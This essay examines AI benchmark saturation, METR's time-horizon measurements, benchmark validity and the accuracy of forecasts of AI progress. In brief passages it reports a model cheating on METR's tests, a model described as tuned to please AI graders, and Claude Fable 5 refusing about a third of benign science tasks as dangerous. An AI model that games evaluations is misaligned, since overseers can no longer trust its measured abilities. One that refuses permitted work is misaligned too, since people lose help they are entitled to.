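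In its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, METR already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, initially had an estimate of about 14.5 hours. METR then corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the figures for strong models, which lowered the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours and attributes its width to the suite's near-saturation.

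When an ordinary benchmark saturates, scores bunch just below the maximum, but a time horizon estimate becomes imprecise, because METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the limit of its ability. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was a little over an hour, which implies a β of about 0.6. On that curve, the model would still complete more than a third of 30-hour tasks, and the suite had no tasks longer than that. The data therefore constrained the lower part of the curve well, while the upper part was determined by the formula.

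As a result, small decisions changed the estimate a lot. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed it from 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. When METR left out the tasks with public solutions, the figure dropped from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic said it had not trained on them. METR also tried replacing the model's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect ones, and the estimate fell to 9 hours even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Without the odd failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

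The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about twice that for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, and Lee thinks this contributed a lot to the impression that progress was accelerating. Claude Opus 4.6 was surely better than its predecessors, but the data could not show whether it was ahead of the trend.

Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the range that METR's tasks could reliably measure. METR tested an early version in March 2026 and estimated its horizon at at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. On May 8, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks. It maintained that the suite could still be used to distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, but not to measure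 the size of the difference. In June, cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol left METR without a robust figure for that model.

Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite was exhausted only at the 50% success level, and that plenty of room remains at 80% or 95%. That is true, and most practical uses need better than 50% reliability. But the room won't last long. If the 80% horizon is a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it roughly was for Claude Opus 4.6, it reaches the same length a little over three doublings later, or about 14 months at 131 days per doubling. The 80% figure is also more sensitive to the choice of curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, reasonable alternatives differed by a factor of two, compared with about 1.5 for the 50% figure.

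### How much of the trend survives?

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less stable, since a systematic error in those human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

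It is unclear whether METR's horizon estimates are more likely to be too high or too low. METR suspects that it overestimates the length of its longest tasks, since extremes in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and it estimates by one method that correcting for this would cut the best models' horizons by about 30%. ErnestScribbler points out that METR's average leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Counting them raises horizons by 28–47%. These corrections roughly cancel, but both are too uncertain to rely on.

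Fithian (2026) questions METR's time scale in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian estimated how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans, instead of assuming that each doubling of time adds the same difficulty. The results were close to METR's assumption over most of the range, but difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Models therefore found it much easier to get from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model generation that crossed this flat stretch would seem to improve unusually fast on METR's chart without an unusual gain in ability. This is relevant to the apparent acceleration after 2023, because GPT-4 was at about 4 minutes and its successors passed through that stretch.

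The long-run trend is therefore better supported than any single point on it, but it still depends on which tasks METR includes. Enlarging the task set in January shortened the doubling time by a fifth, more than any of ErnestScribbler's changes to the human times did.

### Building longer tests

The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks. METR pays its human testers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000 or more. Lee expects recruitment to be a bigger problem than money, because few experienced programmers will leave their jobs for several weeks to take a test. Long tasks are also harder to make realistic, because work that takes a person a month usually involves other people and changing goals, which a self-contained exercise leaves out.

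MirrorCode shows that longer tasks alone don't prevent a benchmark from being saturated. METR and Epoch AI built it as a set of much longer programming tasks in which a model has to recreate existing software. In April 2026, Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recreated a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a task it believed would take a human engineer weeks. According to a METR researcher, MirrorCode seems to have been partly saturated while still in development, and its tasks turned out to be less representative of the existing suite than its developers had hoped.

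The same model thus had a time horizon of about 12 hours on one set of tasks but completed a job on another that would take a person several weeks. Recreating a program probably suits AI well, because the original shows what the result should do. The time a task takes people measures its difficulty for AI only among similar tasks, so a suite of longer tasks of a different kind does not simply extend the old scale.

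METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays press reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR's new suite can now measure performance on far longer tasks, but most of the human times behind these figures are estimates, whereas METR's measure had stood out because it was based on timing people as they did the work.

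### Tests that models still fail

The November update also includes tasks whose results a program can't check. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers judged the evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are only a few such tasks, which makes any trend hard to estimate, but Faisal reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, where a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

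Models can still fail at puzzles too, at least at first. Frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions, when it came out in March 2026. Given what happened to ARC-AGI-2, those low scores are little guide to how long the benchmark will take to saturate.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six recent models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do in their jobs. The six included the two models that top Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, but none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

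## What does a high score show about real work?

If the models that top Epoch AI's index still fall short at Epoch staff's work, the index must miss something that the work requires. This is a problem of construct validity, or how well a test measures what it is meant to measure. OSWorld, for example, tests computer use, but Epoch AI (2025) found that its tasks are simple and often depend on interpreting ambiguous instructions. A model could score higher by getting better at guessing what the instructions mean, without getting better at using a computer.

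A high score can mislead because the model saw the answers during training, because its developers tuned it to the test, or because the tasks are tidier than real ones. Researchers can write new questions to avoid the first problem and use unfamiliar kinds of question to expose the second, but neither helps if the test leaves out what makes the real job hard.

### Answers the model has seen

The best-known case is SWE-benchVerified. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI found that frontier models could recite some of the repairs from memory. It also examined 138 of the 500 tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had tests that rejected working solutions. With about 82 faulty tasks, a model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score about 84%. Above that level, memory becomes a likely explanation for further gains, because a model that remembers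 the original repair can pass even an unfair test. According to Digital Applied (2026), contamination pushed OpenAI to abandon the benchmark.

It is much harder to say how many points contamination adds. Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026) uses code that is not on the public internet, which the company licensed from other firms. The top model, Claude Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8% of its tasks, while the best score on SWE-bench Verified had already reached 81% ten months earlier. But Real-SWE has only ten tasks, and they involve things like billing and tax rules that span several services. They may be harder, so the gap can't be attributed to contamination alone.

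### Tuning to the test, and what CORE-Bench showed

Developers who repeatedly run an agent on the same benchmark will adjust the agent's instructions, tools and time limits until the failures go away. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* that such changes can fit an agent to the quirks of one test even if no answers leak. They looked for signs of this in CORE-Bench, where an agent gets the code and data behind a scientific paper, has to get the code running, and then answers questions about the results.

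By the time Nadgir and colleagues did their study, an agent had come close to the maximum score on the 45 tasks of the hard version. They read the records of what the agents had done, rather than retiring the benchmark and writing a harder one, which is the usual response. They found errors in 15 tasks, including wrong answers in the key and questions that nobody could solve. Another 20 tasks allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from an output file that was already there. Saturation made these problems visible, because weaker agents had rarely got far enough to run into them.

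The faulty tasks were not why the agents did well. After the team corrected or removed them and added new ones, the best agent scored 100% on the resulting 39 tasks, and the next four each scored 97.4%.

To test for tuning, the team assembled 19 tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics, fields that were new to the benchmark or rare in it, and ran 12 agents on both sets. The agents averaged 94% on the 39 tasks and 91% on the 19. One task in the smaller set is worth more than 5 points, so the 3-point difference is not a clear drop. The result calls for some caution because, in the last round of cleaning, the team checked only tasks that agents had failed and discarded five of them, which tends to raise scores. Even so, heavy tuning should have left a bigger gap.

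The saturated benchmark also still separated agents on things other than accuracy:

- GPT-5.3-Codex matched the 97.4% of a GPT-5.4 agent at roughly 60% lower cost.
- GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% with one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts) and 51.3% with another. A leaderboard that credits the model alone would hide this.
- Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks.
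- In repeated runs, agents succeeded 93% of the time but put their average confidence at 32.1%. Their confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The last result suggests that anyone who lets an agent work alone and checks only the cases it is unsure about would be choosing what to check more or less at random.

Finally, five of the authors tested the agents on real work by attempting to reproduce results from 20 published papers, in 25 sessions with an agent and 25 without. Sessions without an agent took an estimated 2.11 times as long, and five of those hit the three-hour limit, so the true speedup was probably larger. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent needed no help beyond setup. This suggests that high scores on this saturated benchmark did carry over to real work, although the participants knew which condition they were in and had a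 stake in the study, and nobody checked whether the reproductions were correct.

### Two models with the same benchmark record

Epoch AI's study *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) is less reassuring. Its tasks include graphic design and planning research projects, and the models have to gather context and use tools as an employee would. When Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho first tried a similar test on his own job, AI failed every task.

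In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. In November, Hong reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a bad sign for any test that uses a model as the grader.

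OpenAI's own figures show the opposite order, with GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of Fable. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Astra led by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step assignments. The comparison is uneven because Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Fable's covers only 113.

Tuning to tests would explain the difference. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger thezvi, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as excellent at very hard problems, poor at working out what the user wanted, and good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. That fits Epoch AI's result, but it is one commentator's impression. A model could also show the same pattern if its developers had neglected office work without tuning it to any test, and Epoch AI is a single employer with its own preferences. The gap does show that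 two models with equal benchmark records can perform very differently at a given workplace.

### Tasks that are cleaner than real ones

Benchmark tasks usually come with a clear goal, all the necessary information and an automatic check, while real tasks often have none of these. An AI's work can also pass a benchmark's tests without being good enough to use. In March 2026, METR reported that people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI repairs they reviewed, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would, so some of the rejected repairs may have been fixable.

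OpenAI's GDPval tests AI models on office work from 44 occupations, using tasks that experienced professionals drew from their own jobs. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that the best models were approaching experts in the quality of their work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval and two similar tests and concluded that progress on them should come with greater usefulness in practice. They added that high scores would not mean AI could take over whole jobs, because the tasks are too well defined and self-contained.

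GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis released on November 2, 2026, removes some of that help. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) describes 206 tasks from 14 specialist companies, in 11 fields ranging from chip design to law. In a finance task that Under30CEO describes, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in some 2,000 files. The model has eight hours by default. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 12% of the work. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* (2026) reports that every model scored zero in law and only one scored above zero in finance. By late November GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead.

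The results of GPT-6 Astra, the third-placed model at launch, show how wide the spread can be:

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | small interactive games without instructions | 99.9% |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | the hardest set of FrontierMath problems | 98% |
| Epoch AI's staff tasks | office and research work | 65% of the marks |
| GDPx | long professional assignments | 9.6% of the tasks |

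The first two figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The last two are not on the same scale, since Epoch AI gives marks for partly successful work. Counting only complete successes makes a big difference. If a task has 20 independent requirements and a model meets each one 95% of the time, it will meet all of them in only 36% of attempts:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

A similar effect probably explains the results on AA-Briefcase, a set of projects built from thousands of emails, chat threads and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of tasks. Weaker models missed files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerge only from combining several sources, and those errors are harder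 for a busy manager to spot.

Unfinished work can still be useful. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* covers a test in which bankers reviewed output from GPT-5.4 and eight other models and found none of it fit to send to a client. They judged 27% of it useless and said 13% needed only light edits, but more than half of the bankers said they would use such output as a starting point.

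Low scores have validity problems too. SemiAnalysis believes that safety filters lowered the scores of several models on GDPx, and GPT-6 Astra would have come first without the three fields where the filters intervened. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam because it mistook science questions for dangerous ones. The companies that supplied the GDPx tasks also sell training data to AI developers, so they have some interest in showing that models still have much to learn. These scores are also rising. On the Remote Labor Index, where human judges compare AI work with that of paid freelancers, the best result rose from 2.5% at launch to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

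Many jobs also require doing the same easy task correctly every time. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a test of whether models can do this, with 544 elementary questions covering 20 basic abilities. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The model should answer each question, and slight variations of it, correctly every time. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of getting it right ten times in a row. Google reports significant progress over the past six months, so this weakness may not last either.

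OpenAI's figures on its own research roughly show the gap between benchmark performance and real work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. That suggests a 50% time horizon of roughly two and a half hours, whereas the best models can finish test tasks that take people about a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that benchmarks favour clearly defined tasks and badly overstate what AI can do at work.

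Forty hours on the tests is four doublings above two and a half hours in real work. That gap is large, but at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, real work would be only a little over a year behind the tests. Naam disputes that this lag is stable and says the gap is growing. He may be right, but researchers probably give their agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down even if the agents were catching up.

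### Mathematics, where the scores carried over

There were good reasons to dismiss the high scores in mathematics. FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a program can check, while a research mathematician has to find a proof, often without knowing whether one exists. An audit also found errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Yet correcting the errors raised the scores and left the ranking of models mostly unchanged, so the mistakes had made the models look less able than they were. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% on the hardest tier in June 2026. In November, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.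 thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, and that more proofs have followed, some of them from Google. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had also helped solve long-open problems before it scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest tier.

People who dismissed the mathematics scores as memory or exam technique were therefore wrong, because no model could have memorised a proof that nobody had found. If anything, the scores understated the models' potential, since a test that stops at 100% could not show that models were about to go beyond what any mathematician had done.

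The proofs say less about reliability, because the failed attempts mostly go unreported. But mathematics doesn't need much reliability. Suppose a model finds a proof in one attempt out of 1,000. In 5,000 independent attempts it will succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

If one of many attempted proofs is correct, a proof checker can easily find it. A bank that received 5,000 versions of a financial model, five of them correct, would have no such way to find those five.

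### What separates the fields?

The most obvious difference is how easily and reliably answers can be checked. This matters in training as well as in use, because developers can only reward a model for good answers if they can recognise them. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* explains that this kind of training began with mathematics because the problems are easy to grade, and only later spread to areas like healthcare and finance. Models are also easy to improve in fields that are easy to test, so high scores there are more likely to reflect real ability.

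Checking can't be the whole explanation, because tests can check software too, and the results there are mixed. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. A second difference is that a mathematical problem contains nearly everything needed to solve it, while a programmer has to know how the rest of the system works and what colleagues will accept, much of which nobody has written down.

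Mathematics needs little context and its answers can be checked, so success there can't show which advantage matters. Fields with only one of them are more informative. Private company code is partly checkable but depends on a lot of context, and the best model resolved 38.8% of those tasks. Scoring a philosophical argument needs little context but has no reliable check, and models did worse than people when METR tried it. CORE-Bench, where scores did carry over, has both advantages, since the agent receives the code and data and its results can be checked against the published paper. This suggests that a field needs both, but the comparison rests on a few small tests, and developers have put far more effort into mathematics than into philosophy.

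If the explanation is right, it is worrying for computer security, because an attack program either works or it doesn't, and the attacker can try again until it does. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to write such programs. Breaking into a real company still takes context that a test may leave out, but poor results in law and finance are no reason to discount that score.

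## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

Forecasters made some of their worst mistakes in mathematics, the field where high benchmark scores turned out to mean the most. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Three years earlier, superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts had given it an 8.6% chance.

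Forecasts of benchmark scores have usually been too low, though people who already expected fast progress have come close. Some forecasts of AI's effects outside benchmarks have been too high and others too low.

### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of its 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. On four measures of AI progress, the two groups gave these probabilities to what then happened:

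| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Brier scores for the gold medal are very bad:

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.95

Experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.84

A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But one event is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 2.3% to many unrelated events, about one in 43 of them will happen, and the forecaster will score 0.95 on each of those. The medal is slightly stronger, though still modest, evidence about which group was closer, because the experts' estimate of its probability was 3.7 times the other group's.

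Bad luck is a less likely explanation for all four results together. But the results are not independent, because the same unexpectedly fast improvement in language models lay behind all of them. The forecasters were not pessimistic about all technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram (superforecasters) or $3.50 (experts) in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

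Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and predicting that the current trend would continue. The institute points out that many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which favours such rules. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the rule that the trend would continue.

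The participants also disagreed about the chance of human extinction by 2100, which the median superforecaster put at 1% and the median expert at 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views. The correlations between near-term accuracy and views on long-term risks were all close to zero, so the results so far give no reason to trust either the worried or the unworried participants more. However, with only 38 questions and participants of similar skill, the study could have missed a weak link.

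### Benchmarks and everything else

Forecasters had also underestimated AI progress before the tournament. In 2021, forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted that the best score on MATH would be about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The actual score was 50%, according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the best model got 68%. Machine-learning researchers learned from such surprises faster than superforecasters, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). By the second year of the contest, the researchers' forecasts had become better calibrated, while superforecasters still expected too little progress.

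Forecasts about other aspects of AI have not shared this bias. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Open Philanthropy (2023) checked where each true value fell in the range of values forecast on Metaculus. If forecasts are unbiased, true values should fall above the forecast median about as often as below it.

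Taken together, the forecasts passed this test. But they underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI publications, and these errors roughly cancelled out. Forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, but the difference could be due to chance.

Open Philanthropy's analyst had good reasons for being wary of the conclusion that AI quickly comes to do well on tests but is slower to affect the world. Some of the questions on computing power concerned the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The number of papers in a given half-year depends partly on conference deadlines. And most of the questions came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, or very soon after.

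Metaculus forecasts about AI weren't very accurate. The numerical ones scored 0.70 on average, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on the site. Higher scores are better, and treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores 0. In its own analysis, Metaculus found that its yes-or-no forecasts about AI had a Brier score of 0.207, only slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

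### A group that expected fast progress

The forecasters in these contests were mostly generalists. A survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, drew a very different crowd. Around the end of 2024, 421 people, many of them readers of its newsletter, predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them thought that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes:

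| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
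| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a strong human solution. Epoch AI revised the OSWorld outcome up from 66.3% after publishing its analysis, so the last entry in the OSWorld row may be based on the older figure.

The group's forecasts were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. So those who expected it sooner did not systematically overestimate the next year's benchmark scores, although many individuals did. Cotra, who came third overall, overestimated nearly every benchmark. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that one of the project's staff did worst on SWE-bench Verified and two did worst on RE-Bench, all because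 they predicted too much progress.

Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, and some respondents had reasoned from momentum. OpenAI's o3 raised the record to 71.7% soon after the survey opened, and they argued that benchmarks saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the S-shaped curve. But the logistic curve is steepest at 50%, and at 88% the same gain in ability adds only about half as many points as at 72%.

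Faulty questions may also have lowered the score. Epoch AI doubts this because it estimates an error rate of 5–10%, and different models had together solved 87% of the tasks. But according to OpenAI's later audit, a model that had not seen the answers could score at most about 84%, so the median forecast of 88% may have been impossible to reach.

The announcement of o3 also provides a rough natural experiment, because it raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24% within weeks of some people's forecasts. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The success of o3 therefore led respondents to overestimate, but it made their forecasts much more accurate.

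Respondents' forecasts for Cybench were 20 points too low. Some judged by how hard the hacking puzzles looked instead of extrapolating the trend. Others expected AI companies not to publish high scores, because success at hacking would invite scrutiny.

The largest miss was on revenue, which grew almost fivefold when many respondents had expected it to double or triple. Part of the problem was the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would give only $19.2 billion. This is the opposite of the Metaculus result, where benchmark scores exceeded the forecasts and economic indicators did not. Respondents also expected the public to worry much more about technology than it did.

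The respondents' forecasts of danger were no better. OpenAI then rated its models' risks as low, medium, high or critical, and respondents estimated the chance that each rating would rise during 2025. The median estimates were 60% for computer security, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The medians' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, though three questions are a very small sample. The largest error was on weapons, because many respondents doubted that a model could give a novice meaningful help with them. They underestimated this ability even though most of the group thought AI could be catastrophic.

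In a new survey that closed in January, AI Digest and its partners asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2026, so the forecasts can't be checked yet.

### How sure were the forecasters?

A forecaster can predict the right direction and still be far too sure of the details. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) showed this before any of the outcomes were known. In late 2024, Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning and computer security researcher, had asked readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. For numerical questions, readers gave a range they were 90% sure contained the answer.

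One question was what share of human competitors the best AI would beat in a programming contest. The readers gave ranges so narrow and so far apart that at least half of the readers will be wrong whatever the result, although anyone who had no idea could have answered "0% to 100%". Carlini found that readers were overconfident on every question, whether they expected AI to take everyone's job or thought it would never be useful.

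The respondents to AI Digest's survey did much better. Weighted by the number of answers, about 77% of their 80% ranges contained the outcome. The share varied by question, from 87% on SWE-bench Verified down to 58% on revenue, and the average covers only seven outcomes. Fewer than 40% of respondents gave ranges at all, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest. The respondents were also forecasting one year ahead, rather than two or more, and mostly on benchmarks with a visible trend.

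Forecasts in the Metaculus tournament were also overprecise. When a forecast was too high, the true value was more likely to be below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, the true value would have been between the 10th and 50th percentiles four times as often as below the 10th.

Forecasters with an excellent record can still get later forecasts wrong. In 2016, 352 AI experts estimated when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that the outcomes had fallen outside their 90% ranges only once, when they were too sure that AI would beat people at the video game *Angry Birds*. Forecasts from a second survey in mid-2022 were much less accurate. Experts thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay or answering simple factual questions better than an expert could. According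 to Planned Obsolescence, ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

### What the expert panel expected

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, which can show whether success changes their minds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced its panel, known as LEAP, which has 339 experts as well as superforecasters and members of the public.

In the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, panellists estimated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the averages rose only slightly over those nine months of very fast progress, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50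 to 7.89 among superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than a point and 11% moved down by more than a point.

The panel's short-term forecasts suggest that it should have changed its predictions more. In a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, panellists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The longest reported so far was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which nearly reached the median forecast with more than seven months of the year left.

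The median expert predicted slower progress than either of METR's trends implied, right after a run of successes. The forecast rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December means one doubling about every 216 days. METR's doubling time since 2019 is 196 days, which would give 3.7 hours, and its doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, which would give 5.8.

The same panellists gave 2030 as their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours, and superforecasters gave 2028. If the horizon grew from Claude Mythos Preview's figure at even the slower of METR's two rates, it would reach eight hours in early 2027.

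Progress in mathematics also came sooner than this panel expected. Bazir reports in *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030* that experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Claude had helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, by November 2026.

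Extrapolation worked much better for AI's own ability to forecast. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* gave the best model a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in late 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced probable parity in July 2026, a few months earlier than the linear projection but well within the interval. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best models could not compete with the best human forecasters. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence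 now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

### A disputed question

LEAP gave its panellists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. It asked them what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario, in which AI would do things like compress years of research into days, was 23%. The institute reported this as the average expert seeing a 23% chance of that scenario, and critics noticed that the panellists had estimated something different.

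The two numbers can differ a lot. Take an expert who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress, and who thinks that 90% of the panel would recognise it if it came and that 20% would choose "rapid" even if it didn't. This expert should expect a vote share of

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36

or 36%. The reported 23% could therefore stand for a much lower probability of rapid progress. It could also stand for 23%, if panellists misread the question and gave their own probability, as at least one of them admitted doing. The institute corrected its report. In its defence, nobody can objectively score a forecast about a loosely described scenario, whereas anyone can check a vote share in 2030.

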